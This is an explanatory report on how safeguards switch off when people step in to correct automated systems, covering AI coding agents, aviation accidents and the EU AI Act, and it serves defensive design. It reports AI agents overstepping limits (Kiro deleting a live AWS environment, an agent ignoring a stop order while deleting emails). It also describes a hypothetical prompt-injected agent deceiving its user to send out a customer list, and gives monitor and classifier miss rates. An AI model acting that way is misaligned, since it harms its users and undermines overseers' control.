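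In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), failed after engineers let an AI coding agent called Kiro make changes to it. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to GeekWire, those sources said the interruption lasted 13 hours. It affected Cost Explorer, a service customers use to track their spending, in one region in mainland China.

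The newspaper's sources said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. According to Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*, they also said that the engineers did not need the second person's approval that was normally required. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent inherited an engineer's elevated access and so bypassed the two-person approval for changes to live systems.

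Amazon rejected the newspaper's account of the cause. It blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It called the event extremely limited and said no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro, by default, asks for authorisation before acting.

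These accounts conflict less than the argument over blame suggests. As Amazon says, a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment. But the agent's involvement still matters, because a company that gives an engineer special access relies on that engineer's judgment, and an agent with the same access can make decisions the engineer never considers. Amazon did not say in its statement whether anyone approved the deletion or whether the engineer had set Kiro to act without asking.

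It is also unclear whether the two-person rule was mandatory for every role. Amazon says it introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems after the incident. If review had only been customary for some roles before then, Kiro may have gone through an existing gap, and "bypassed" would be too strong a word.

The incident therefore only partly matches the file-server case. In both, a person's authority took the place of a check on the machine's actions. But as far as the published accounts show, nobody in the incident took over a step and left the agent to finish the rest.

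Amazon also disputes how often this has happened. Its employees told the Financial Times about a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company. Fortune (2026) later reported that an internal Amazon document prepared for a meeting had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone removed the reference before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of those incidents had involved AI, and that AI did not cause it.

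### What a count of 695 incidents can and cannot show

Wang and colleagues have made the broadest attempt to classify such failures. They sorted 695 incidents from two public AI incident databases into 12 types, with many incidents belonging to more than one. The incidents span 2016 to 2026 and involve chatbots and voice assistants as well as agents that act on their own.

One type, "intervention or handoff failure", covers attempts to stop, override or take over a system that failed to restore human control, so it is not a count of lost safeguards. It includes 42 incidents. The user was involved at each step in 25 of them, and the system was working more independently in the other 17. In one example, a safety researcher at Meta told an agent to stop deleting her emails, but it continued. She had to go to her computer to end the program, and had lost more than 200 messages by then.

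None of the 12 types covers interventions that worked but switched off a protection, so such incidents could be among the 695 under other headings. Wang and colleagues placed Kiro with 44 cases in which authority granted for one purpose had extended to another. The figure of 42 therefore cannot be used to estimate how often people lose safeguards by stepping in, or even to set an upper or lower limit.

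Wang and colleagues make clear that the numbers are not rates for any type of failure either, because the cases come from public reports, which favour severe outcomes and consumer products and rarely include mistakes that a company caught internally. They also found that neither database records how many actions the system took after the last human input, or whether there was a checkpoint before the harm. Without those details, a reader of the database entry for a deleted folder could not tell whether a classifier had missed the command or had stopped running when the user changed modes.

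## Does the person's attention make up for the lost safeguard?

Designers who let a safeguard lapse when a person steps in assume that the person's attention will replace it. That assumption fails if the person doesn't notice that the safeguard is off, and so takes no extra care, or if they know it is off but still miss the dangerous action.

For more than thirty years, aviation researchers have been testing whether pilots notice mode changes. The evidence on whether people catch an AI agent's dangerous actions is much newer, and a lot of it comes from the companies that make the agents.

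### Do pilots notice that a mode has changed?

In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) had 20 airline pilots each fly a simulated Boeing 737-300 from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in airline service, and six were finishing their training on it. An instructor played the second pilot and the air traffic controller. An observer recorded what each pilot did and asked about the automation during quiet parts of the flight.

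Just before takeoff, the pilots had to say how they would abandon the takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Below 64 knots, this autothrottle drives the thrust levers to takeoff power and pushes them forward again if the pilot pulls them back. Above 64 knots, it switches to a hold mode, and the levers stay where the pilot puts them. So at 40 knots, the pilot has to disconnect the autothrottle as well as pull the levers back.

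Only four of the 20 pilots mentioned disconnecting the autothrottle without being prompted, and one of those thought it was just standard procedure. Three of the other 16 realised their mistake when the researchers asked whether they would also disconnect it. Some of the 16 could describe correctly how the autothrottle worked but had not applied that knowledge to the problem.

These were spoken answers, and a pilot who felt the levers creeping forward might have reacted sensibly. But the result shows how hard it is to apply a rule from one situation to another. The pilots needed the hold mode to control the levers on this takeoff, whereas on Asiana 214 a similar mode gave the pilot control of the levers but removed the low-speed protection.

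Later in the flight, the researchers cut off the simulated radio signal that guides a landing aircraft down to the runway. The symbols that depended on it disappeared from the display, while the aircraft kept descending at the same rate. Sarter and Woods did not time the pilots exactly, but some took several minutes to notice, even while looking straight at the display. The researchers concluded that removing a symbol is a poor way to tell someone about a problem. A user has even less to notice when an agent's classifier silently stops running, because the classifier may never have had a symbol.

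Sarter later ran an experiment with Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens, published in 2007, that tracked where pilots looked. Mumaw (2000), in *What's it doing now?*, describes the set-up. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, made a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Instructions from air traffic control made them change modes repeatedly. On three occasions, the researchers also made the display show a mode that was wrong for that part of the flight.

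Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, give the share of genuine mode changes that pilots did not look at within 20 seconds:

| Type of mode change | Not looked at within 20 seconds |
|---|---|
| The pilot made the change | 34% |
| The automation made it, and the pilot could expect it | 31% |
| The automation made it, and it was less expected | 40% |

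The first row is the most relevant because an intervention is a change that the person makes. Pilots checked the display after their own changes about as often as they did after expected automatic ones. Some of that 34 percent is probably harmless, since a pilot who has just pressed a button has a good idea of the new mode. But the pilot knows only what they requested until they look at the display to see what the system did, and even the display may not show the side effects.

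Looking at the display did not help much either. Each of the three false modes stayed on the display for several minutes, and about half of the pilots looked at it. In total, there were 31 cases in which a pilot looked at a false mode, and the pilot said it was wrong in only one of them.

The pilots also had to deal with a real mode that would keep the aircraft at cruising height when it was time to descend. Four of the 20 made sure they were in the right mode before then. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that nine of the other 16 looked at the wrong mode and did nothing about it. Many pilots whose aircraft did not descend were surprised.

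Mumaw and colleagues also describe a separate experiment that found much the same with complete crews. Six crews flew a simulated 737 from Amsterdam to London twice. They did not look at 40 percent of the mode changes within 20 seconds. Their airline's policy was to check each new mode on the display and then call it out, but they made only 146 callouts for 521 changes. In 114 of those callouts, the pilot spoke before looking. These pilots were often announcing the mode they expected, so their callouts were a weak check on whether the plane had entered that mode.

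Eye-tracking data can understate or overstate what a pilot notices. Mumaw and Billman point out that a pilot can pick up some changes from the corner of the eye, so not looking directly at a change does not prove that the pilot was unaware of it. Pilots also daydream while their eyes rest on an instrument. The 31 looks at a false mode suggest that looking without noticing, or simply not understanding what is displayed, is at least as serious a problem as noticing without looking.

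### Why people miss these changes

During autopilot approaches in the 747 experiment, pilots spent about 2 percent of their viewing time on the mode display and 14 percent on the instrument that shows whether the aircraft is level. This is sensible, because the flight instruments show what the aircraft is doing now. But a protection has no effect on those instruments until something triggers it, so a pilot could watch them perfectly and still not learn that the protection was off.

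Some changes are also hard to predict from the action that causes them. Sarter and Woods discuss the 1990 crash of an Airbus at Bangalore. The aircraft had a mode called open descent, in which the engines went to idle and the automation ignored any altitude limits the crew had programmed. A pilot could choose this mode by pulling a knob, but it also came on if the pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target.

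By their account, the pilot did not realise how close the aircraft was to the previous target, and so had no reason to expect or look for a mode change. The pilot meant to change a number, but doing so also removed the altitude limits. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

People come to expect a protection everywhere because they rarely meet a situation that proves them wrong. Sarter and Woods found that pilots got by with a few well-practised methods and seldom faced situations in which their beliefs were wrong. The experienced pilots did much better than the trainees on only three of the tasks. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

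A safeguard is an extreme case of this problem. Low-speed protection is needed so rarely that a pilot can fly an aircraft for years without learning that some modes lack it.

People may also treat the machine too much like a colleague. Seven pilots in the 1993 experiment entered a new target for the automation but forgot to turn on a mode that would act on it. Sarter and Woods suggest that the pilots were communicating with the system as they would with another crew member, who would have understood what they wanted. The same habit would explain much of the file-server user's behavior, since a human assistant who had been checking every command would not stop because the boss corrected one.

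These percentages do not apply directly to people who use AI agents. Pilots train to monitor modes, and the experimenters chose situations they expected to be confusing. Most users of coding agents have no such training, but unlike a pilot on approach, they can stop and read the screen for as long as they like. Still, if professionals miss a third of the changes they make themselves, a designer should not count on an office worker to notice a small change in a status bar.

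### What a 93 percent approval rate shows

Some users know the classifier has stopped, because the agent starts asking them to approve its actions. They then have to judge each one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. The company warns of approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

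The warning is plausible, but the 93 percent approval rate does not prove it. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times, and ten of the actions are dangerous. A careful user and a careless user could each refuse 70 requests, which gives both an approval rate of 93 percent. The careful user's refusals include all ten dangerous actions, while the careless user refuses more or less at random and so stops about one of them.

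Most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless, so any good reviewer will approve most of it. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which does not tire, approves about 99 percent of requests. People also refuse actions for reasons unrelated to safety, such as having thought of a better way to do the job. The important measure is how many of the dangerous actions people approve, and the 93 percent figure does not measure that.

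Users' efforts to avoid prompts are better evidence of fatigue. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how frustrated users of OpenAI's Codex switch to full access, which has neither prompts nor a sandbox. Others write very broad approval rules. Within OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had pre-approved every command beginning with "python". One person's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the protections turned off.

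These people work at a company that builds the agent, so they probably didn't act out of ignorance. Like the nurses with their infusion pumps, they seem to have given up useful warnings because they got too many about harmless things.

Trębacz and colleagues add that some users approve commands they do not fully understand. More attention would not help these users much, because a person who cannot read a shell script will not find the dangerous line in it.

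### How well the automatic reviewers do

A person who replaces an automatic reviewer should be judged against the reviewer's own error rates. A false positive is a harmless action that the reviewer blocks, and a false negative is a dangerous action that it lets through. The table shows results from the developers' own tests. OpenAI reports the share of dangerous actions caught, which is converted here to the share missed.

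| Reviewer | Test set | Size | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's classifier | Real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Claude Code's classifier | Real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Claude Code's classifier | Artificial attempts to send private data out | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
| Codex's Auto-review | Real requests from OpenAI staff to act outside the sandbox | Not given | Refused 0.9% |
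| Codex's Auto-review | Artificial actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Not given | Missed 9.7% |
| Codex's Auto-review | Artificial attacks through hidden instructions | Not given | Missed 0.7% |
| Codex's Auto-review | Whole sessions from a hard benchmark, MonitoringBench | Not given | Missed 3.9% |

The 17 percent miss rate is the most useful of these numbers because the agent actually tried to take those actions. It is also the least certain, because it comes from about nine misses in only 52 cases, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The set therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier might do better or worse on those.

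Anthropic could have had fewer misses if it had accepted more interruptions. Its classifier works in two stages. A fast filter checks each action first, with instructions to block when in doubt. By itself, this filter missed only 6.6 percent of the 52 actions, but it also blocked 8.5 percent of the harmless ones. A slower stage then rechecks the blocked actions and releases nearly all of the harmless ones, along with some that are dangerous.

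OpenAI's results look better, but the two companies used different tests, so the results do not show that its reviewer is better. The result for hidden instructions also covers only some kinds of attack. When Trębacz and colleagues include destructive deletions and tampering with data, the share missed rises from 0.7 to 9.8 percent. They say most of the extra misses were not very serious and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed with the reviewer. Testers who deliberately tried to mislead Auto-review sometimes succeeded.

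The companies have since improved on the models behind both sets of results. Claude Code's classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6, and Auto-review on GPT-5.4 Thinking. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at spotting risks and working out what the user wanted, so today's reviewers may well miss less.

OpenAI also illustrates how Auto-review reduces interruptions, using a set of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and need no review. Auto-review approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue after four of those refusals and stops to ask the user after the other three. Without Auto-review, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests. A person who gets three questions can think about each of them, which is hard to do with 720.

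A person would have to refuse about 83 percent of the 52 real cases to do as well as Claude Code's classifier. Neither company reports what share people would have refused. Anthropic writes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and that it should not replace careful human review where the stakes are high. That seems right, but someone who has stepped in to fix one command is probably not reviewing the others that carefully.

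### Watching an agent on deceptive websites

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, measured how well people supervise an agent while it works. Dark patterns are website designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make. The researchers built 16 imitation shopping, video and social media sites, each with one dark pattern, such as a pre-ticked box to share the user's data or an extra item added to the basket.

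Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone. For the other eight, they watched recordings of OpenAI's browser agent, Operator. They could let a recording continue, which counted as approval, or skip the rest of the task. The researchers did not tell the participants that the study was about dark patterns.

Supervision helped overall. Averaged over the 16 tasks, people avoided the trick 72 percent of the time when working alone and about 85 percent when supervising. Tang and colleagues write that people did better as supervisors in 14 tasks, but their table shows an improvement in ten, no change in four and a worse result in two. Only about ten people did each task in each condition, so the results for single tasks are rough.

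The agent deserves some of the credit. When the researchers had tested Operator by itself, it avoided 11 of the tricks and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five were also the ones on which the supervisors did worst:

| Trick | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Box already ticked to share data | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
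| Pressure to disclose personal details | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised as unimportant | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

These are the tasks in which the agent showed caution by passing the decision to a person. On the last three, half or more of the people then let the trick succeed because they did not see what was wrong. Many had come to accept compulsory registration as normal, for example, because so many real websites require it. People had no reason to be tired, since each watched only eight recordings.

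Supervising also narrowed what people looked at. Several participants examined only the product the agent had chosen and missed the manipulation around the others. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Participants reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66 percent of the supervised tasks, compared with 59 percent when they worked alone. Eight said they switched between the agent's written plan and its actions on the page, and often missed actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had done something.

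People noticed less but still avoided more. Tang and colleagues explain that supervisors often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as agreeing to terms without scrolling through them. That counted as avoiding the trick even if the person never spotted it. Stopping early is a good habit, but supervisors lost nothing by it in this experiment, and someone who needs groceries delivered by six would probably be slower to give up.

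The participants were also watching short recordings with nothing else to do. A user who lets an agent carry on with forty commands may be reading email. The experiment is therefore more likely to overstate than understate how well people supervise agents in everyday use, at least for tricks of this kind.

### What people catch that software misses

People have a large advantage because they know what they want. When the website in the experiment slipped an extra item into the basket, 70 percent of the people working alone noticed and corrected it, and everyone supervising avoided it. One of the other agents that Tang and colleagues tested, which ran on Claude 3.7, noted the duplicate item and went to the checkout anyway.

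Claude Code's classifier is weakest at judging whether the user has consented to an action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it correctly identified the danger, such as overwriting the project's shared history, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user may have told the agent to clean up a proposed code change without meaning that it could overwrite anything. The user doesn't have to infer consent from a few messages, as the classifier does, because they remember what they meant.

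The user may also know things about the environment that nobody has written down. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow a risky action if it lacks this context. For example, if an engineer knows that the server called "test2" runs the payroll but the classifier has only the name, the classifier might well let the agent wipe it.

People do use this knowledge to stop agents. Some of Anthropic's 52 real cases exist only because an employee read a prompt and refused it. Participants in the web study almost always checked what the agent was doing when it asked them directly, for example before it placed an order. People give more attention to a prompt at the right moment than to a stream of activity on a screen.

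So the designers' assumption is partly true. A person who steps in to correct a folder name is the best judge of which folder they meant, and may need no classifier for that one command. They lose this advantage on commands they don't read, and it helps little with a script they can't follow or a command that only looks routine.

People and classifiers tend to miss different things, so using both should catch more than using either alone. Suppose the classifier misses 17 percent of dangerous actions and a person misses half (an invented figure). If their mistakes were unrelated, about 8 or 9 percent would get past both. Switching off the classifier because the person has arrived would raise that to 50 percent. The real benefit of keeping both could be smaller, because people may read less carefully when they know software is also checking.

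## When should a safeguard give way to the person?

The case for keeping an agent's classifier running when a person steps in is based only on the harm from dangerous actions that get through. But a safeguard can also do harm by stopping a person from doing the right thing.

Safeguards work from measurements or predictions, and either can be wrong. A car might mistake thick smoke for a wall and brake while its driver is fleeing a wildfire. Designers can prepare only for emergencies they have imagined, and few would have imagined that one. Another reason to let people override safeguards is that courts and employers usually hold the person at the controls responsible for what happens, and it is unfair to blame someone for an outcome they had no power to change.

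Responsibility is a weaker reason than the others for switching a safeguard off. A captain needs the final say over where the aircraft goes, but can have it without silencing the stall warning. Faulty measurements are a much better reason, as two aviation cases show.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots of a 737 raise the nose by pulling back the control column, which moves the elevators, hinged surfaces on the tail. An electric motor can also tilt the stabiliser, the larger surface that carries the elevators. Pilots call this trimming, and it saves them from holding the column in place. If the stabiliser tilts too far, the elevators cannot counteract it.

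On earlier 737s, pulling back the control column cut off any electric command to trim the nose down. The 737 MAX had larger engines that affected its handling near a stall, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which trimmed the nose down when a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at a high angle. Pilots reach such angles by pulling back the column, which would have cut off MCAS's trim, so Boeing disabled the cutout while MCAS was active.

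Pilots still had two ways to stop MCAS. Switches on the control wheel reversed the trim, but if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down again. Cutout switches behind the thrust levers disconnected the trim motor, and the pilots then had to turn a wheel by hand to trim.

According to KNKT's final report on Lion Air Flight 610, an engineer in Bali fitted a sensor on 28 October 2018 that read about 21 degrees too high. On the flight to Jakarta that evening, MCAS activated 12 times in 3 minutes and 40 seconds before the crew used the cutout switches. They landed safely and set the switches back to normal, but the captain did not report having used them.

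The next morning the same aircraft left Jakarta with 189 people on board. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times in about five minutes by trimming the nose back up. He then handed control to the first officer without telling him about the trimming, and the first officer's corrections were too short. In the table, a trim setting of zero is fully nose-down.

| Seconds before the recording ended | MCAS trimmed nose-down for | Trim setting afterwards | Pull on the column | First officer then trimmed nose-up for |
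|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 8 seconds | 3.4 | Not stated | 1 second |
| 39 | 3 seconds | 2.9 | 29 kg | 5 seconds, in two presses |
| 27 | 8 seconds | 1.3 | 37 kg | 2 seconds |
| 11 | 4 seconds | 0.3 | 42 kg | 2 seconds |

The pull peaked at about 47 kg, above the 34 kg that US rules allow for a short effort with both hands. Everyone on board died. Another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 after a similar false reading.

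Both Lion Air crews began by pulling back the column, which on an older 737 would have interrupted the nose-down trim. Boeing's manuals did not mention MCAS, so the pilots could not have learned from them that pulling back would not stop it. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds and fully counter MCAS with opposite trim. KNKT also criticised the crew of Flight 610, who coordinated poorly and took minutes to find a checklist. But even the crew who solved the problem needed almost four minutes.

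During development, Boeing had increased the maximum stabiliser movement per MCAS activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The stabiliser could move only 4.2 degrees nose-down, so two uncorrected activations were enough to reach that limit. A safeguard that is strong and hard to override needs very reliable information, yet MCAS relied on a single sensor.

The FAA (2021) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated activations as the first two safety issues in its review of the aircraft. According to GlobalSpec's *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash*, the redesigned MCAS activates only if both of the aircraft's sensors agree, and responds only once to a false reading. Pilots can always overcome it with the control column.

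### Lufthansa 1829

Two sensors can give the same wrong reading. On 5 November 2014, Lufthansa Flight 1829, an Airbus A321, left Bilbao for Munich with 109 people on board. About eight minutes after take-off, two of its three angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wings meet the air, froze and kept showing about 4.5 degrees, according to an interim report from Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU (2015).

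The A321's stall protection in Normal Law depends on the angle of attack. Once that angle passes a threshold, the position of the pilot's stick commands a particular angle of attack. Releasing the stick commands the threshold angle, and pulling it fully back commands the maximum. The threshold and the maximum are both lower at higher speeds.

As the aircraft neared 31,000 ft, the threshold fell to 4.2 degrees, just below the frozen reading. The autopilot allowed one degree more, so nothing happened until the co-pilot noticed something odd on the speed display and disconnected the autopilot. By taking control, the co-pilot immediately activated the safeguard, which lowered the nose.

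The frozen reading could not fall however far the nose dropped, so the computers kept lowering the nose. The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 ft a minute. After about 45 seconds the captain took over, pulled fully back and levelled off at 27,000 ft. According to SKYbrary's *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014*, the aircraft had lost 4,000 ft.

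To stay level, the captain had to keep the stick about two-thirds of the way back, because the computers stopped lowering the nose only when the stick requested the same angle as the frozen reading, 4.5 degrees. When the autopilot disconnected, the stick could request anything from 4.2 to 5.8 degrees, so a light pull would in principle have been enough. As the aircraft sped up, both ends of that range fell, and requesting 4.5 degrees took a harder pull. At a high enough speed, even a full pull would have requested less than 4.5 degrees, and the computers would have kept lowering the nose. Airbus later warned crews that this could happen.

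The computers also compared the three sensors and rejected the one that disagreed with the others. It was the only one working.

The crew found no suitable procedure in their handbook. They reset two flight computers in turn, without effect, and sent messages to Lufthansa's technicians on the ground. They also switched off the third sensor's data unit, which did not help. The technicians then worked out from readings the aircraft had sent that the other two sensors might have frozen. At 8:59, 55 minutes after disconnecting the autopilot, the crew switched off the second sensor's data unit.

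Because the third unit had already been rejected, this put the aircraft into Alternate Law and ended the false protection. The captain no longer had to hold the stick back, the autopilot worked again, and the aircraft landed safely at 9:49. AirAsia 8501 stalled in the same reduced mode, but its pilots entered it suddenly and unintentionally. The Lufthansa crew chose it in level flight, on advice, and had 50 minutes to get used to it.

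A month later, Airbus told crews to switch off two of the three data units if the fault recurred, and European regulators made the procedure compulsory the next day. EASA (2012), the European aviation safety agency, had already prescribed the same remedy for a sudden jump in the protection's speed band, in an emergency directive for the same family of aircraft. A later rule summarised by the U.S. Department of Transportation also required airlines to replace certain sensor models.

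### Hard limits and soft limits

Airbus's limits are hard, so a pilot in Normal Law cannot exceed them by pulling harder. Boeing's 777 has soft limits. Its control wheel pushes back once the aircraft banks past about 35 degrees, and the column gets heavier near a stall, but a pilot can overcome this resistance with more force.

BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014) shows the value of automatic protection. It describes an Air France A321 whose speed fell unnoticed on approach to Paris in July 2012 until the protection activated. The aircraft landed undamaged. But a soft limit might have worked just as well, because the pilots were not trying to fly slowly. AirAsia 8501 is better evidence for hard limits. Its pilots kept pulling back during the stall, and people who do that may well override a soft limit too.

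On the Lufthansa flight, a soft limit would have let the co-pilot pull against the false protection and probably stop the descent sooner. Neither a soft limit nor a hard one helps when the sensors fail to detect the danger. The Flight Safety Foundation describes an A320 that stalled near Perpignan in 2008 while its crew were doing low-speed checks at a fairly low altitude. They did not know that ice had blocked the angle-of-attack sensors, and all seven people on board died.

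Force is also a poor sign that the pilot is right. A frightened pilot may pull very hard in the wrong direction, and the boy and co-pilot on Aeroflot 593 disconnected part of the autopilot without meaning to. The first officer of Lion Air 610 pulled as hard as he could in the right direction but could not overcome the stabiliser. That crash shows that an override requiring more force works only if the pilot is strong enough, although MCAS was not a soft limit like the 777's.

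These cases cannot show which design is safer overall. Comparing the two manufacturers' accident rates would not show this either, because their aircraft also differ in age, cockpit design and crew training. Published cases probably make hard limits look worse than they are, since a limit that prevents a stall may lead only to a minor incident report, while one that forces the nose down gets a full investigation. A hard limit seems defensible to me if the crew can switch it off quickly and know how, but nobody had told the Lufthansa crew which switch to use.

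### Three kinds of override

A person who overrides a machine may want to stop it, act in its place, or let it exceed a limit. Software often handles all three with a single switch to manual control, but each should affect different safeguards.

| What the person wants | What should give way | What should stay on |
|---|---|---|
| To stop the machine | Anything that could refuse or delay the stop | Warnings, and functions that bring the machine to a safe state |
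| To act in its place | Checks on whether the person wants that action | Warnings about the action, and all checks on what the machine does next |
| To let it exceed a limit | That limit, for that action | Every other limit |

Pilots must be able to stop a safeguard that moves the controls, such as MCAS, because it can crash the aircraft if it is wrong. A safeguard that only blocks actions, such as a classifier or a pump's dose limit, usually leaves things as they were, and the person can often do the job another way. The case for an off switch is therefore much stronger for MCAS than for a classifier. There is still a case for one on safeguards that only block actions, because a drug cabinet that won't open can delay urgent treatment.

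Stopping an automated system should also leave the person able to do the job. The 737 MAX's cutout switches disabled the pilots' own electric trim along with MCAS, so they had to trim with the hand wheel.

When someone performs an action in the agent's place, as the file-server user did, an approval prompt for that action is redundant. But the classifier could still flag a danger the person has missed, and the agent's later commands still need checking.

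The Key Largo crash is a harder case. McGee overrode the cruise control's speed by pressing the accelerator, so there was some reason for the 45 mph limit to give way. There was no reason for the collision warning to give way, and emergency braking should do so only when the driver's action shows that the driver has seen the danger, which is the test in UN Regulation 152.

Letting the machine exceed a limit carries the most risk, because it then keeps acting with more freedom than its designers intended. A special setting with a capped volume would have been enough for the nurses who briefly needed a higher rate to fill new tubing. The drug cabinet's override at Vanderbilt could have skipped the pharmacist's review but still required a separate confirmation for any paralysing drug.

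The drawback of narrow overrides is that, in an emergency, people may not know which limit is in the way or have time to lift several. The Lufthansa crew gave up most of their protections to get rid of one. But this mainly supports having a fast, broad stop that lets the person take over the work. It is a weak reason to let a machine carry on without limits, because nobody has time to watch it in an emergency.

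An override may also be the first sign of a fault. The Lion Air captain's log entry didn't mention the use of the cutout switches, so the engineer in Jakarta spent the night before the crash working on air-pressure lines and an electrical connector.

### A faulty classifier and a hostile web page

Suppose a server's disk is filling up and will bring down a shop's website in ten minutes. An agent proposes to delete some old log files, but its classifier mislabels them as customer records and blocks the command. The user, who knows what the files are, can stop the agent and delete them manually, or allow the agent to run that exact command once. Turning off the classifier for the whole session would be no faster and would leave every later command unchecked.

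Asking the user to approve each flagged command works less well if the classifier is wrong about almost everything, because a user who has to approve forty harmless commands one by one will soon stop reading them. It is then reasonable to suspend the classifier if the sandbox stays on and the user keeps the task short enough to follow. Adding more classifiers would help only if they fail for different reasons. Two that rely on the same misleading file name could outvote a third that is right, just as the frozen sensors outvoted the working one on the Lufthansa flight.

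Now suppose the classifier is right. The agent has read a web page with hidden instructions to send the shop's customer list to an outside server. The classifier blocks the upload. Still following those instructions, the agent tells the user that a faulty filter is blocking a routine backup and asks for permission to continue. To the user, this looks just like the problem with the log files.

Stopping the agent works here, as long as the stop does not depend on the agent's cooperation. Having the user take over is less safe than it seems, because the agent might give them a command that leaks the list when they paste it in. A classifier that also read the user's commands could warn them and still let them decide.

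Permission for a single upload does not solve the problem either, since one upload is all the attacker needs. Some limits should therefore hold regardless of any approval given during the session. A user who needs to send private data to an unfamiliar address can check the address themselves, then change the rule in settings that the agent cannot edit. Codex already has something similar, in that its reviewer can refuse an action again when policy does not let the user overrule it.

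The software often cannot determine whether the user or the classifier is right, so the choice depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose users who override the classifier are right 99 times out of 100, and each wrong refusal wastes ten minutes. Refusing all 100 requests would waste 16.5 hours. If the one mistaken override would leak a customer list, it would harm most companies far more than the lost time, so the software should refuse. If it would delete a file that the company can restore from a backup, it would do far less harm than the refusals, so the software should let users override the classifier.

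### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act deals with human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
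- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

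Article 14 does not apply directly to cars or aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws, and the July 2026 changes moved machinery into the same group. Article 14 also does not apply to most coding agents, unless someone uses them for a high-risk purpose. It could apply to an insulin pump whose software counts as AI.

The article covers stopping a system and overriding its output, but it does not address safeguards that switch off when a person does either. Its requirement for a safe state applies to a system that has halted. A system could let a person reverse one decision, carry on without its other checks, and still comply with the wording on overrides.

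Other duties might fill part of this gap. A provider could hardly claim that overseers understand a system's limits if nobody told them that an override turns off a check. Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise when they interact with people. It is uncertain whether regulators will read these duties that way. The EU said that one reason for the delay was the late preparation of technical standards, and those standards could still require providers to list the safeguards that each override suspends.

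## How can a team find these gaps before an accident does?

A team that builds an agent doesn't have to wait for a technical standard before listing the safeguards that each override suspends. For a small system, a spreadsheet is enough:

1. List the modes, including any that the system enters by itself after a fault or when an administrator changes a setting.
2. List the hazards, and mark the modes in which each one can happen.
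3. List the safeguards and the hazards that each one covers, meaning that it prevents them, blocks them or warns of them.
4. Record which safeguards are active in each mode. Use the code or a trial run for this, because manuals leave things out, as Boeing's training slides did with autothrottle wake-up.

S(m) is the set of safeguards active in mode m. Switching from mode m to mode n turns off the safeguards in S(m) − S(n), which are those active in m but not in n. Losing a safeguard is often harmless, but it leaves a gap when a hazard it covered is still possible in n and no safeguard active in n covers it.

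A system with k modes has k(k − 1) mode changes to check, because it can switch from each mode to k − 1 others and each direction counts separately.

### A worked example

Suppose a coding agent looks after a shop's website. In Auto mode, it runs commands by itself. In Ask, it runs each command only after the user approves it. In Shared, the user types some of the commands and the agent runs the rest. In User only, the agent is stopped.

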